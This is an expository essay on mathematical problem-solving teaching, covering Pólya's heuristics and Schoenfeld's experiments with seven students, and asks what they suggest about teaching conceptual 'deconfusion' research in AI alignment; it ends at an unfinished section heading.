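# Mathematical problem-solving teaching from Pólya to Schoenfeld, and what it predicts for teaching deconfusion in AI alignment

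## What is deconfusion, and why compare it with solving mathematics problems?

Deconfusion is research that aims to make a muddled topic possible to think about clearly, usually by finding better concepts and questions. The word comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems whose behaviour matches what people intend. Researchers in alignment theory, the conceptual part of that field, ask what words such as "goal", "agent" and "optimization" would have to mean before anyone could make reliable claims about very capable systems, including ones that nobody has built yet.

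Deconfusion is difficult partly because intentions are hard to write down. Taylor and colleagues (2016) note that naive attempts to formalize a satisfactory objective usually produce functions that turn out to reward behaviour nobody wanted. A newcomer often has no agreed question, let alone a method for answering it, and it is not obvious how to teach the skill.

Mathematics teachers have faced a related difficulty for much longer. In 1945 the mathematician George Pólya described general strategies that mathematicians use on unfamiliar problems, and teachers have been trying to teach these strategies ever since. Alan Schoenfeld, who did the best-known studies of these attempts, recalls that Pólya's ideas drew him from mathematics into education (Schoenfeld, 2024).

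### Two accounts of deconfusion

The usual definition of deconfusion comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) uses the word to mean, roughly, making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His first example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. By twenty he was no longer confused. The best mathematicians of 1700 had been confused too, and he was no better a mathematician than they were, but Georg Cantor and others had since worked out better concepts. For Cantor, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole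 numbers plus eight more objects can be paired off with the whole numbers, so "8 plus infinity is infinity" is true in this sense. The question about subtraction has no single answer, because taking one infinite collection away from another can leave nothing, eight things or infinitely many.

Soares thinks alignment is full of questions still at the earlier stage. For example, some of the dangers he worries about seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, whereas Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, reason only about a board. But it is unclear what reasoning about the real world means. It can't mean that the system considers possibilities that literally include reality itself, because ancient people reasoned perfectly well without any notion that physical equations describe the universe. Perhaps the system has to build a small internal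 representation of everything, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares doesn't answer these questions and suspects that they are themselves confused. He writes, "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he thinks researchers cannot yet do this for alignment.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who came from the theory of distributed computing, started from that definition and built something more specific on it. For Shimi (2021), in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, deconfusion means breaking a confusing idea down into parts that one already understands, always with some application in mind. He lists signs that a person is confused in the relevant way:

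- asserting one thing and later its opposite;
- holding so many intuitions that no common core emerges;
- sliding between two meanings of a word without noticing;
- having intuitions that cover only a small corner of the cases;
- disagreeing with someone and never finding the point on which the disagreement turns;
- suspecting that the available vocabulary cuts the world in the wrong places.

He calls the end product a "handle" on the concept. The best handle is a formal definition with an argument that it captures the right idea. For some purposes, a definition in plainer terms, a list of examples or even a story is enough. When the basic terms are inadequate, the researcher has to build a new language first, or find a translation into a field that already has one, as Claude Shannon did when he linked electronic circuits to Boolean logic.

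People disagree about how broadly the word "deconfusion" applies. Soares introduced it to explain MIRI's own work on foundations. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page still lists this narrow sense, a particular branch of alignment research, alongside a broad one that applies to any domain. Shimi takes the broad view, and even credits a chef with deconfusing what cooking techniques do to food. He also argues that lacking a mathematical model doesn't by itself make someone confused, since people think clearly about many things they have no such model for. Shimi insists that deconfusion have an application, and some early readers objected that some deconfusion has none. He replied that anything can count as an application, including curiosity. This answers the objection, but the requirement then excludes very little.

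A student who has not yet read the textbook is confused in the ordinary sense, but Shimi does not count closing that gap as deconfusion. Soares stresses that once somebody has done the work of deconfusion, other people can learn the result, which is how he came to understand infinity at twenty. This distinction matters for teaching because a lecture on Cantor only passes on the result, and teaching someone to do what Cantor did is a different and much less familiar task.

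### Mechanical methods before and after Turing

Logic offers a well-documented example of the whole process. Logicians used to speak informally of "effective" or "mechanical" methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines such a method as a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result after finitely many steps, that a person could follow with only pencil and paper, and that requires no insight or ingenuity. Truth tables are one example, since anyone with enough patience can use them to check by rote whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case. But the informal account doesn't specify what it means for a step to require no insight.

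The gap became serious in 1928, when David Hilbert asked whether there is an effective method for deciding if any given formula of first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", is provable. A logician could answer yes just by producing a method, which colleagues would recognise as they recognise truth tables. But answering no requires ruling out every possible method, and a logician can hardly do that without saying exactly what a method is.

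Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact replacement in 1936. Church identified effective calculability with a class of functions whose values one can obtain by repeated substitution. Kurt Gödel thought this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Turing began with a human clerk doing sums on a strip of squared paper. The clerk can recognise only finitely many symbols, sees a limited number of squares at once, alters one square at a time, and acts on what is in view and on one of finitely many "states of mind". Turing argued that a simple abstract machine can do the work of any such clerk, and he proved that no such machine can settle Hilbert's question for every formula. Church had reached the same negative answer a few months earlier, and the two definitions describe exactly the same functions. Turing's version convinced Gödel, who later remarked that logicians "had not perceived the sharp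 concept of mechanical procedures sharply" before it.

No proof can show that an exact definition matches an informal idea. The evidence for identifying the effectively calculable functions with Turing's class is that every such function anyone has examined falls within it, and that every rival analysis has led to the same class. Emil Post warned in 1936 that disguising this identification as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing's work analyzes the intuitive concept. Turing's machines handle symbols, so somebody has to match the symbols with numbers, and Rescorla argues that this step is circular.

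### Where solving a problem stops being deconfusion

When Steven Byrnes, a reader of Shimi's essay, asked whether any good alignment research was not deconfusion, Shimi said there was plenty. He gave the example of proposed solutions to alignment such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In his view, these may begin with a little deconfusion, but most of the work is problem solving. He said much the same of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, once researchers have clarified what they are searching for. Alex Turner's research includes both kinds of work. Shimi counts Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking as deconfusion, and Turner's use of the resulting measure to study power-seeking as ordinary work on a defined problem.

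Deconfusion consists largely of problem formulation, which means deciding what the question is, which concepts it uses, what is given and what would count as an answer. This makes any comparison with mathematics teaching awkward, because mathematics students usually start with a problem that somebody else has stated. Getting better at solving stated geometry problems does not obviously make someone better at deciding what "reasoning about the real world" should mean.

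The line between deconfusion and solving a stated problem is less clear than Shimi's examples suggest, and he acknowledges that deconfusion almost always plays some part in alignment research. Turing's work involved both. Hilbert had already stated the question, which in Shimi's vocabulary was the application, and trying to answer it required making the concept of a method precise. This is only one case, and a famous success. It shows that the two activities can occur in the same piece of work, but it doesn't show that practice at one improves the other.

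### Why the comparison is still attractive

Both kinds of teacher are trying to prepare people for problems they have no method for solving. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, defines problem solving as trying to achieve an outcome without knowing a way to achieve it. He conjectured, with support from evidence in other fields, that his framework for explaining success and failure would apply well beyond mathematics. One of his examples is writing an essay, where a writer who loses track of the argument can spend hours on text they later discard.

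The stronger reason for the comparison is that mathematics education researchers have measured the results of teaching problem solving. A teacher can set unfamiliar problems before and after a course and count how many the students solve. Deconfusion has no test as convenient. Soares concedes that, for the moment, people must judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. Schoenfeld (1980) asked whether anyone can accurately describe the strategies that expert mathematicians use, and whether anyone can teach students to use them. Someone designing a course in deconfusion would have to ask the same two questions about the strategies used in deconfusion.

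Schoenfeld recalls that when he started work in 1975, Pólya's descriptions of mathematicians' strategies felt right to mathematicians, but nobody had managed to teach students to use those strategies effectively. Similarly, if an alignment researcher recognises their own habits in an essay on research method, that is some evidence that the essay is accurate, but hardly any evidence that a beginner could learn from it.

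Schoenfeld also acknowledges the limits of his early studies. People worked briefly in a laboratory, alone or in pairs, on problems he had chosen, with the goal fixed in advance and little social contact. He points out that outside the laboratory, goals and even problems often change as people work. Deconfusion is an extreme case of this, so we need research on how people pose problems and define concepts as well as findings about set problems.

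### The basic terms, on one triangle

Writers on mathematics education have used their central terms loosely. In *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld (1992) found that "problem solving" had been used to mean everything from rote exercises to professional research. He quotes an arithmetic book from 1897 that calculates the cost of ploughing 32 acres at $3.75 an acre by noting that $3.75 is three eighths of $10, then sets more "problems" that can be solved the same way. A set of lecture slides, also titled *Learning to Think Mathematically*, has a better example, which can illustrate all the terms. The problem is to choose three points on a circle so that the triangle they form has the largest possible area, and to justify the choice.

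This question is a **problem** for a student who has never met one like it, and an **exercise** for someone who has practised a routine for finding maxima. A task is a problem when the person attempting it knows no method for it, however easy or hard the work is. Solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns by hand would be gruelling, but Schoenfeld does not call it a problem for himself because he knows how to go about it. Finding the area of an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 1 is also an exercise for anyone who knows school geometry (the answer is 3√3/4, or about 1.30).

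A **heuristic** is a general strategy that may help with an unfamiliar problem but does not guarantee a solution. One that works here is to vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. If two corners of the triangle are fixed, so is the base between them. The area is half the base times the height, so it is largest when the third corner is at the point of the circle farthest from the base, which makes the other two sides equal. Any triangle with two unequal sides can therefore be enlarged by moving the corner where those sides meet. This rules out every triangle except the equilateral one, so if a largest triangle exists (it does, though a careful proof has to show why), it is equilateral. A **cue** is a feature of a problem that might bring a strategy to mind, in this case that all three points are free to move at once.

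The slides describe two students who guessed, correctly, that the triangle should be equilateral and began computing its area. Twenty minutes later their teacher asked how knowing the area would help them, and they couldn't say. They were able to do the calculation, but they never stopped to notice that the area of one triangle alone doesn't show whether another is larger. They lacked what Schoenfeld calls **control**, which means deciding what to try, checking progress and changing course while working. (The term is unrelated to controlling AI systems.) *Helping students become proficient problem solvers Part I* (2023), a review concerned mainly with physics teaching, reports Schoenfeld's finding that beginners tend to explore at length without asking whether they are getting anywhere.

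**Metacognition** is the broader term for what people know about their own thinking and how they regulate it. A student who knows that she tends to calculate before she has a plan has metacognitive knowledge, and she exercises control when she catches herself doing it and stops. Schoenfeld complained that the word "metacognition" had "multiple and almost disjoint meanings", so it is clearer to say "control" when that is what we mean. He treats **beliefs** separately, as the assumptions about mathematics that shape what students try and when they give up. For instance, students who have only done short exercises may conclude that every problem takes five minutes or less, and abandon one they could have solved.

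**Transfer** means applying what was learned on one kind of task to a different kind. If the student later looks for the box with the greatest volume for a given surface area, holds one edge fixed, and finds that the other two should be equal, she has transferred the strategy from plane to solid geometry. Changing one line at a time to find the fault in a computer program would apply it to a less similar task. Muddled questions about AI are even less similar to set mathematics problems.

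The triangle problem also shows that using a named heuristic still takes judgment. Pólya advises trying an easier related problem, but Schoenfeld counted at least a dozen ways to make one, depending on the original. The two students could have followed the advice by switching to a smaller circle and learned nothing. They needed to pick an easier problem that suited this one, and to drop it if it didn't help. The claim to test against the evidence from mathematics is that heuristics help people little unless they also learn when to use them.

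## What did Pólya propose to teach?

George Pólya (1887–1985) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked in Zürich and later at Stanford University. In the preface to his best-known book, *How to Solve It* (1945), he recalls being bothered as a student that he could see a lecturer's solution was correct but not how anyone would have thought of it. He wanted to study how people find solutions, and he revived an old name for that study, "heuristic". Later writers use the word for the individual strategies.

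The mathematician Ian Stewart, in his 1990 foreword to Pólya's *How to Solve It*, explains that Pólya thought his students knew enough mathematics and could carry out the techniques, but were bad at directing their own thinking. This was perhaps because nobody had told them that problem-solving strategies existed.

### Four phases and their questions

The core of the book is a short list of questions, which Pólya sorts into four phases of work. In a condensed form they are:

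| Phase | What the solver asks |
|---|---|
| Understand the problem | What is the unknown? What are the data, and what condition connects them? Does the condition settle the answer? Would a figure or some notation help? |
| Devise a plan | Have I solved a related problem? Can I use its result or its method? Can I restate this one, solve part of it, or try an easier one first? Have I used all the data? |
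| Carry out the plan | Can I see that each step is right? Can I prove it? |
| Look back | Can I check the answer, or get it another way? Where else could I use the result or the method? |

The unknown is what the solver has to find, the data are what the solver is given, and the condition links them. For a theorem, the solver asks about the hypothesis and the conclusion instead. Pólya considered finding a plan the main achievement and thought carrying it out took mostly patience. He allowed that a student with a bright idea might skip straight to the answer. He thought the worst case was a student who starts calculating before understanding the problem, as Schoenfeld's two students did with the equilateral triangle.

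### The diagonal of a box

Pólya's main classroom example is finding the diagonal of a rectangular box from its length, width and height. The diagonal runs through the box from one corner to the opposite one. The students know Pythagoras' theorem but very little solid geometry, so the teacher uses the classroom as the box.

The teacher first asks what the unknown is, and the students say it is the length of the diagonal. They name the data as the length, width and height of the box, label these a, b and c, and call the diagonal x. The teacher then asks whether the condition is enough to determine x. It is, because the three lengths fix the box and the box fixes its diagonal. The students have now separated what they want from what they have, and they know there is a definite answer, though the teacher has not yet hinted at a method.

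Next the teacher asks whether the students know a related problem, and nobody replies. The teacher asks whether they know one with the same unknown, but they have never done a problem about the diagonal of a box. The teacher points out that a diagonal is a piece of a straight line, and asks whether they have ever had to find the length of a line. They have, when finding a side of a right triangle. They could use the same method here, except that their figure doesn't contain a triangle. The teacher asks whether they could add something to the figure that would let them use the old problem. When nobody answers, the teacher asks whether they can see any triangle in the figure.

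At this point, Pólya hopes, a student draws the triangle that has x as its longest side. One of its shorter sides is the height c, and the other is the diagonal of the floor. Before letting anyone calculate, the teacher asks whether they know both shorter sides. They know c, and they realise that the floor diagonal, y, is the longest side of another right triangle with sides a and b. So they have a plan, and they can write:

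x² = y² + c²

y² = a² + b²

x = √(a² + b² + c²)

The teacher may ask whether students can see that the triangle with sides x, y and c has a right angle. Pólya advises against asking beginners to prove it, since this side question could become the main difficulty.

In the looking-back stage, the teacher asks for several checks. All three data should appear in the formula, and they do. Length, width and height play the same role in the problem, so swapping them should leave the formula unchanged. If the height shrinks to zero, the formula should become √(a² + b²), the diagonal of a rectangle, and it does. Any of these checks could expose a mistake, and Pólya expects them to also make the formula easier to remember.

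Finally, the teacher asks where else the students could use the result. Pólya remarks that a dull student will suggest the diagonal of the cafeteria. He prefers a problem about a flagpole in the middle of a flat roof measuring 21 yards by 16. Four cables run from a point 6 yards up the pole to the corners of the roof. Each cable is the diagonal of a box measuring 10.5 by 8 by 6 yards, so it is 14.5 yards long.

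The same list allows other routes to the formula. The teacher could begin with the simpler problem of finding the diagonal of a rectangle. Or a student might work out √(a² + b²) and get stuck. The teacher could then ask whether she has used all the data. That would draw her attention to the missing c and give her a good chance of spotting the second triangle.

### The dictionary of heuristic

Most of the book is a "Short Dictionary of Heuristic", 67 alphabetical articles that explain the thinking behind the list.

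The opening article is about **analogy**. Pólya asks for the centre of gravity of a solid tetrahedron, a shape with four triangular faces, and starts with a flat triangle instead. If the triangle is cut into thin strips parallel to one side, each strip balances at its midpoint, and the midpoints all lie on the line from the opposite corner to the middle of that side. The centre of gravity therefore lies on this line, and on the two similar lines from the other corners. The same argument works for the tetrahedron, with planes in place of lines. Analogy can also suggest the answer before anyone has proved it. The centre of gravity divides a rod 1:1 and divides each of these lines in the triangle 2:1, measured from the corner, so a reasonable guess for the tetrahedron is 3:1. Pólya thought it foolish to treat such a guess as certain, and at least as foolish to ignore it.

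**Auxiliary elements** are things the solver adds to a problem, like the triangle inside the box. Pólya wants a reason for each addition, even if it is only that the new figure looks more familiar.

**Decomposing and recombining** means taking a problem apart and putting the pieces together differently. One way is to drop part of the condition. To fit a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides, the student first draws squares with only three corners in the right place. The fourth corners of these squares all lie on a straight line, and the required square's fourth corner is where that line meets the remaining side.

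**Induction** is discovering a general law from particular cases. Someone might notice that the first four cubes add up to a square (1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100) and wonder whether this always happens. (Mathematical induction is a method of proof, and Pólya regretted the similar name.) **Specialisation** goes from a general case to a particular one. For example, one can quickly check the formula for the volume of a pyramid with its top cut off by shrinking the top face to a point, which should give the volume of an ordinary pyramid. **Working backwards** means starting from the unknown, which Pólya thought was usually better than starting from the data. **Variation of the problem** means replacing the problem with a different one, and it covers most of the other strategies.

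### How the student is supposed to learn the questions

Pólya compares problem solving to swimming, which people learn by imitating others and then practising. A teacher who helps with one problem should also prepare the student to solve the next one alone. The teacher therefore begins with a general question from the list and gets more specific only as far as necessary. When solving a problem at the board, the teacher should ask the same questions aloud.

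The list is short so that students meet the same questions repeatedly. A student who has often found a question helpful should start asking it without a prompt. Sooner or later the student will reach the right idea by asking it, and Pólya believed that students learn how to use the question from this success.

Pólya's example of a bad question is "Could you apply the theorem of Pythagoras?" A student who is far from the solution won't see the point of it, and one who is close has almost nothing left to do. The question also doesn't help with the next problem. Worst of all, the student can't tell how the teacher came up with the question, so it looks like a conjuring trick.

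This theory is sensible, but it leaves much to be worked out in practice. Five times in the box lesson, the teacher asks a question and the students say nothing. The question that finally helps, about a triangle in the figure, is nearly as specific as the one about Pythagoras. It is better mainly because the students can see from the earlier questions where it came from. The teacher also knows which way to narrow the questions because they already know the solution, while a student working alone has to choose without knowing it.

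### What he said about choosing a strategy

Pólya also gives advice on choosing a related problem. He points out that most problems are related to too many others, and recommends looking for one with the same or a similar unknown. He warns that working on an easier substitute problem takes time from the original and that this time may be wasted, so choosing one requires judgment. The substitute might look more manageable, teach a useful method, or be attractive, and sometimes the only reason to try it is that the solver is sick of the original. He says there is no infallible way to find a good one.

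Some of his advice is more specific. A solver who knows little about a technical term beyond its definition should use the definition, but one who knows many theorems about it may do better to use one of them. Solvers should understand the whole problem before going into details, and then go into only as much detail as necessary.

Pólya also saw that a solver who tries one variation after another may forget the original problem, and he suggests the question about using all the data as a way to return to it. In an article on diagnosing students' weaknesses, he describes some who rush into calculation without a plan and others who wait for an idea and do nothing to hurry it along. These are failures of what Schoenfeld later called control. Pólya's remedy is for the teacher to insist on the relevant questions from the list.

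Much of this advice helps a solver judge an idea they already have. For example, Pólya says that a good intermediate unknown is easier to find than the original unknown and useful for finding it. The floor diagonal of the box meets both requirements, but a student can only check this after thinking of it. Classroom studies can test whether students learn to come up with such ideas through practice.

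### Restating and inventing problems

Pólya wrote about changing problems and making new ones as well as solving set problems, though later discussions of him often concentrate on the solving. In one example, a student has to construct the point where a particular line meets a parabola, given only the parabola's focus and directrix. By definition, every point of a parabola is equally far from a fixed point (the focus) and a fixed line (the directrix), so the student can restate the task without the unfamiliar words, as finding a point on one line that is equally far from a given point and a second line. Pólya stresses that the student has to draw the two distances and use the fact that they are equal, not just recite the definition.

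Sometimes there are several definitions to choose from. A sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre, but it is also the surface a circle sweeps out when it spins around a diameter. Archimedes used the spinning circle to find the sphere's area, because it suggested approximating the sphere with slices of cones.

Restating a problem can be the main step in solving it. Suppose the problem is to find a plane that contains a given line and cuts a regular octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, into two equal volumes. This looks hard, but it becomes easier when the question is about any solid with a centre of symmetry. The plane through the line and the centre halves every such solid, including the octahedron. Pólya says that the main achievement in solving the original problem was inventing the more general one.

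Pólya gives several recipes for new problems. The solver can swap the unknown with one of the data, and look for the height of a box given its diagonal, length and width. Or the solver can let something vary, such as the size of a sphere growing from the centre of a cube. Pólya suggests that the teacher describe the sphere and ask the students what they would try to calculate. They might choose its radius when it reaches the faces, the edges and the corners. (For a cube with edges of length 2, the radii are 1, √2 and √3.) He considers a student's mathematical experience incomplete if the student has never solved a problem they invented themselves. But he admits that easy new problems tend to be dull and that many others are too hard to solve, so finding a good one takes experience, taste and luck.

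This is closer to problem formulation than Pólya's reputation suggests, but it starts from clear concepts. A student can look up "parabola", but Soares could not look up what "reasoning about the real world" should mean. Pólya limits the question about using all the data to problems that are "perfectly stated", and says practical problems usually aren't.

### The later books, and what his evidence was

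Pólya continued this line of thought in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). Its two volumes cover how mathematicians arrive at conjectures and how confident they should be in a conjecture before they can prove it, as with the 3:1 guess about the tetrahedron. In the preface he concedes that nobody really knows how a discovery happened, and promises instead a likely story of how it could have happened.

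Pólya's *Mathematical Discovery* (two volumes, 1962 and 1965) combines further examples with an account of his principles of teaching. It opens with a pattern more specific than anything on the 1945 list. The solver finds a point by splitting the condition into two parts, drawing the line or curve that satisfies each, and seeing where they cross.

Pólya based all of this on watching himself think, reading how earlier mathematicians worked, and teaching. In the preface to *How to Solve It*, he claims only the authority of some experience in solving problems and teaching mathematics at various levels. He quotes René Descartes, who as a young man tried to reinvent things he had heard about and noticed that he was following rules, and Bernard Bolzano, who set out to write down the methods that able people usually follow without realising it. Leonhard Euler influenced him more than any other mathematician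 because, as Pólya put it, Euler "explained how he found his results".

Much of this consists of successful people describing their own thinking afterwards. Pólya writes that experience shows the questions help students very often, but he gives no figures and doesn't compare classes taught with and without them. The box lesson is a model dialogue, and he doesn't present it as a record of a real class. He calls his list a first attempt that could be improved, and advises teachers to try the method a few times first to see how their students take to it and how much time it needs.

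## Did students taught Pólya's heuristics solve more problems?

Researchers began to measure the effects of teaching heuristics in the 1960s, and for more than a decade their results were weak.

James Wilson (1967) and J. P. Smith (1973) wrote dissertations comparing general heuristics with task-specific ones, such as proving trigonometric identities by rewriting everything in sines and cosines and then simplifying. Wilson, Fernandez and Hadaway (2023), in *Mathematical Problem Solving*, report that teaching task-specific heuristics worked better in both studies. These results count against Pólya's list, which consists almost entirely of general heuristics. Schoenfeld's 1992 review makes the stronger claim that the heuristics looked general but didn't transfer to new domains.

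Wilson, however, found that general heuristics had some use once students had learned task-specific ones. Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, called Smith's results less optimistic than Wilson's.

Kilpatrick (1967), Lucas (1974) and Kantowski (1977) all found that students who used heuristics more tended to score higher on tests, but Schoenfeld describes the effects as relatively small. Even a large correlation would not show that using heuristics caused the higher scores, because a student who is good at mathematics may both score well and think of more strategies.

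According to Rott and Gawlick (2014), in *Explizites oder implizites Heurismentraining*, Lucas also divided 30 university students into two groups that both practised solving problems for eight weeks. One group was given detailed information about heuristics as well, and it did slightly better. Schoenfeld found Lucas's results suggestive but hard to interpret, because too many other things often vary at once in real classrooms.

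Kantowski spent several months teaching heuristics for geometry proofs to eight ninth-graders, with no comparison group. Wilson and colleagues report that she saw little sign of students looking back at their solutions, even though she had stressed it. Teachers on a year-long course that Wilson ran had the same trouble with looking back, Pólya's fourth phase. Among other things, they blamed pressure to cover the syllabus and students' belief that the point of a problem is to get the answer.

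Goldberg got somewhat more encouraging results when she taught heuristics to non-mathematics majors taking number theory. Schoenfeld thought her dissertation gave some evidence that explicit teaching had improved the students' ability to construct proofs.

At the end of the 1970s, reviewers still had little to recommend to teachers. Harvey and Romberg (1980), who compiled the decade's dissertations on problem solving, called the teaching of strategies "promising", but it had not yet fulfilled that promise. The mathematician Edward Begle (1979) was more pessimistic. Schoenfeld quotes him as saying that strategies were so often specific to the problem and the student that looking for a few that everyone should learn was "far too simplistic".

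Even if Begle's objection is correct, a student might still benefit from learning a strategy that suits the problem they are working on. Schoenfeld tested this on a small scale.

### An experiment with seven students

Schoenfeld wanted to know whether explaining a strategy helps students more than just giving them problems where it works. He recruited seven volunteers from advanced mathematics courses at the University of California, Berkeley, all majoring in mathematics or science. He randomly chose four to learn heuristics, while the other three only practised. There were five strategies:

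- draw a diagram if at all possible;
- if the problem contains a whole number n that can vary, work out the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and look for a pattern;
- consider assuming that the statement is false and showing that this leads to a contradiction;
- consider a similar problem with fewer variables;
- try to establish subgoals, by getting part of the answer or breaking the problem into easier pieces.

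Students worked individually. The first test had five problems, one suited to each strategy. Students had up to 20 minutes for each problem and thought aloud as they worked. They then had five practice sessions over two weeks, with four problems in each. These 20 problems included the five from the first test. The second test had five new problems similar to the practice problems. Schoenfeld thought a short experiment needed this similarity, partly because Smith had found so little transfer.

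In the practice sessions, students worked on each problem for up to 15 minutes, then read a solution and listened to a similar one on tape. Schoenfeld used tapes so that his enthusiasm couldn't favour one group. Colleagues listened to the tapes for both groups and noticed no difference in clarity or enthusiasm.

Both groups saw the same written solutions, but the heuristics students' copies had notes showing where the strategy came in. For example, one problem asked for the sum of the series

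1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … + 1/(n(n + 1))

The first four sums are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which suggests that the answer is n/(n + 1). To prove this, suppose that the first k terms do add up to k/(k + 1). Adding the next term gives

k/(k + 1) + 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) = (k + 1)²/((k + 1)(k + 2)) = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

The formula therefore still works with one more term, and since it works for the first term, it works for every n. The practice-only students heard a taped suggestion to calculate a few of the sums and see what happens. The heuristics students heard the same suggestion on their tape, and were also told that the n in the problem was the cue to try it.

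During the second test, the experimenter interrupted every five minutes. Students had to stop, take a deep breath, look over their work and decide whether to continue in the same direction. The experimenter also told the heuristics students to look over their list of strategies, which they had in front of them throughout.

### The scores

This table gives the number of problems each student solved completely. The numbers in brackets give how many more the student almost solved and would clearly have finished with another five or ten minutes.

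| Student | Group | First test | Second test | Change in complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Practice only | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 0 |
| P2 | Practice only | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | +1 |
| P3 | Practice only | 2 (0) | 1 (0) | −1 |
| H1 | Heuristics | 2 (1) | 5 (0) | +3 |
| H2 | Heuristics | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | +2 |
| H3 | Heuristics | 2 (0) | 4 (1) | +2 |
| H4 | Heuristics | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | +2 |

The heuristics students improved by an average of 2.25 problems and the practice-only students by 0. Each heuristics student improved more than any practice-only student. If the teaching made no difference, the chance that the four heuristics students would have the four biggest improvements was 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to pick four students out of seven. If near-solutions count as solutions, the average improvements are 2.25 and 0.33, and each heuristics student still improved more than any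 practice-only student.

However, the ordering holds only for improvement. On the second test, H2, H4, P1 and P2 each solved two problems. The practice-only students had started higher, averaging 1.7 problems on the first test against 1.0 for the heuristics students. Schoenfeld argued for comparing improvements because students can differ a lot in ability before an experiment starts. This is reasonable, but the choice matters a great deal with so few students. On second-test scores alone, 6 of the 35 possible ways to divide the students would give the heuristics group a total at least as high as its actual total, so chance would produce such a result about one time in six.

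### How each student approached one inequality

Scores can't show whether the strategies caused the improvement, so Schoenfeld compared the transcripts of all seven students on one problem from the second test. They had to prove that, for any positive numbers p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / (pqrs) ≥ 16

The left side is the product of four factors of the form (x² + 1)/x. A student who tries the problem with one variable needs to show only that (x² + 1)/x is at least 2. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 is at least 2x, and dividing by x gives the result. Multiplying four of these inequalities together shows that the left side is at least 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

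P2 and P3 went straight into complicated algebra and were still looking for a clever factorisation after 15 minutes. P2 then tried setting p = q and r = s, but got no further. P3 found that setting all the variables to 1 gives exactly 16, then ran out of time.

P1 saw within seconds that she needed to show (p² + 1)/p is at least 2. She then tried to prove it by induction, which works through the whole numbers one at a time and so can't cover every positive p. She ended with an accurate sketch of the graph but no proof. When the experimenter asked what she would do if the sketch weren't enough, she said she could find the minimum by calculus, and this earned her a score of "almost".

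Nobody had told P1 about the fewer-variables strategy. She said afterwards that she had noticed the practice solutions starting with one or two variables whenever a problem had many. On the first test, she had spent 20 minutes doing algebra on a four-variable inequality, so she seems to have learned the strategy from practice.

Three of the four heuristics students solved the problem. H1 immediately called it a "fewer variable problem" and worked on a two-variable version for about eight minutes. Then she thought of trying one variable and finished in another four minutes. H2 went down the list in order. He didn't think he could draw a diagram, there was no whole number n, and assuming the opposite didn't seem to make sense, so he tried fewer variables and had a solution within five minutes.

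H3 started with the same sort of algebra as P2 and P3. She had the list of strategies in front of her, and her transcripts show that she could use the fewer-variables strategy, but she ignored it until the five-minute interruption. Then she looked at the list, chose the right strategy, worked on the two-variable version for a few minutes and solved the problem.

H4 spent about eight minutes trying to disprove the inequality before he realised his logic was wrong. He then wrote the left side as four similar factors and tried some values of p. This brought him to the one-variable problem, but he was still far from a proof when time ran out.

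Like H3, another student needed the interruption. She had started solving a pair of simultaneous equations algebraically and was well into an incorrect solution when the experimenter told her to stop and reconsider. She said, "Oh, sure: draw a diagram", and solved the problem easily. Schoenfeld concluded that students need to learn when to use a strategy as well as how to use it. He thought the heuristics group would have left a number of problems unsolved without the interruptions. These were fairly good students whose habits had worked for years, so he considered it naive to expect 20 practice problems to change those habits much.

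### Which strategies the students learned

The results differed between the five strategies:

| Strategy | Problem on the second test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer variables | Prove the four-variable inequality | Three of the four heuristics students solved it, and one practice-only student almost did |
| Try n = 1, 2, 3… | Count the subsets of a set with n members | All four heuristics students solved it, and no practice-only student did |
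| Draw a diagram | Find how many solutions a pair of equations has as the number a varies | Students who drew a diagram had an easier time |
| Contradiction | Prove that the greatest common divisor of two numbers is unique | The groups did about equally well |
| Subgoals | Prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6 | No clear result |

The subsets problem is the best evidence that practice alone was not enough. Sets with one, two and three members have 2, 4 and 8 subsets, and the number keeps doubling because each existing subset can either include a new member or leave it out, so a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets. The practice-only students had worked on four problems that they could solve by trying small values of n. One was to count the lines that can be drawn through pairs of n points, and Schoenfeld thought it similar enough to the subsets problem that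 some transfer was likely. But none of these students tried small values on the test. Afterwards they could quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, so they hadn't forgotten them.

The results were unclear partly because of how Schoenfeld had chosen and taught the material. The greatest common divisor is by definition the largest number that divides both given numbers, so some students couldn't see that there was anything to prove. Others got lost in the mechanics of a proof by contradiction.

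The divisibility problem has natural subgoals, since one can show separately that the product is divisible by 2 and by 3. But Schoenfeld admitted that "subgoals" is a convenient name for a class of different skills. He called it "at best naive" to have expected students to learn them from so few problems.

The two strategies with the clearest results had obvious cues. A student can see that a problem has an n or a lot of variables before having any idea how to solve it. Schoenfeld suggested looking for similar cues for other strategies and teaching those too. Such cues are much harder to describe for subgoals and for many of the strategies in Pólya's dictionary.

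### What else could explain the difference?

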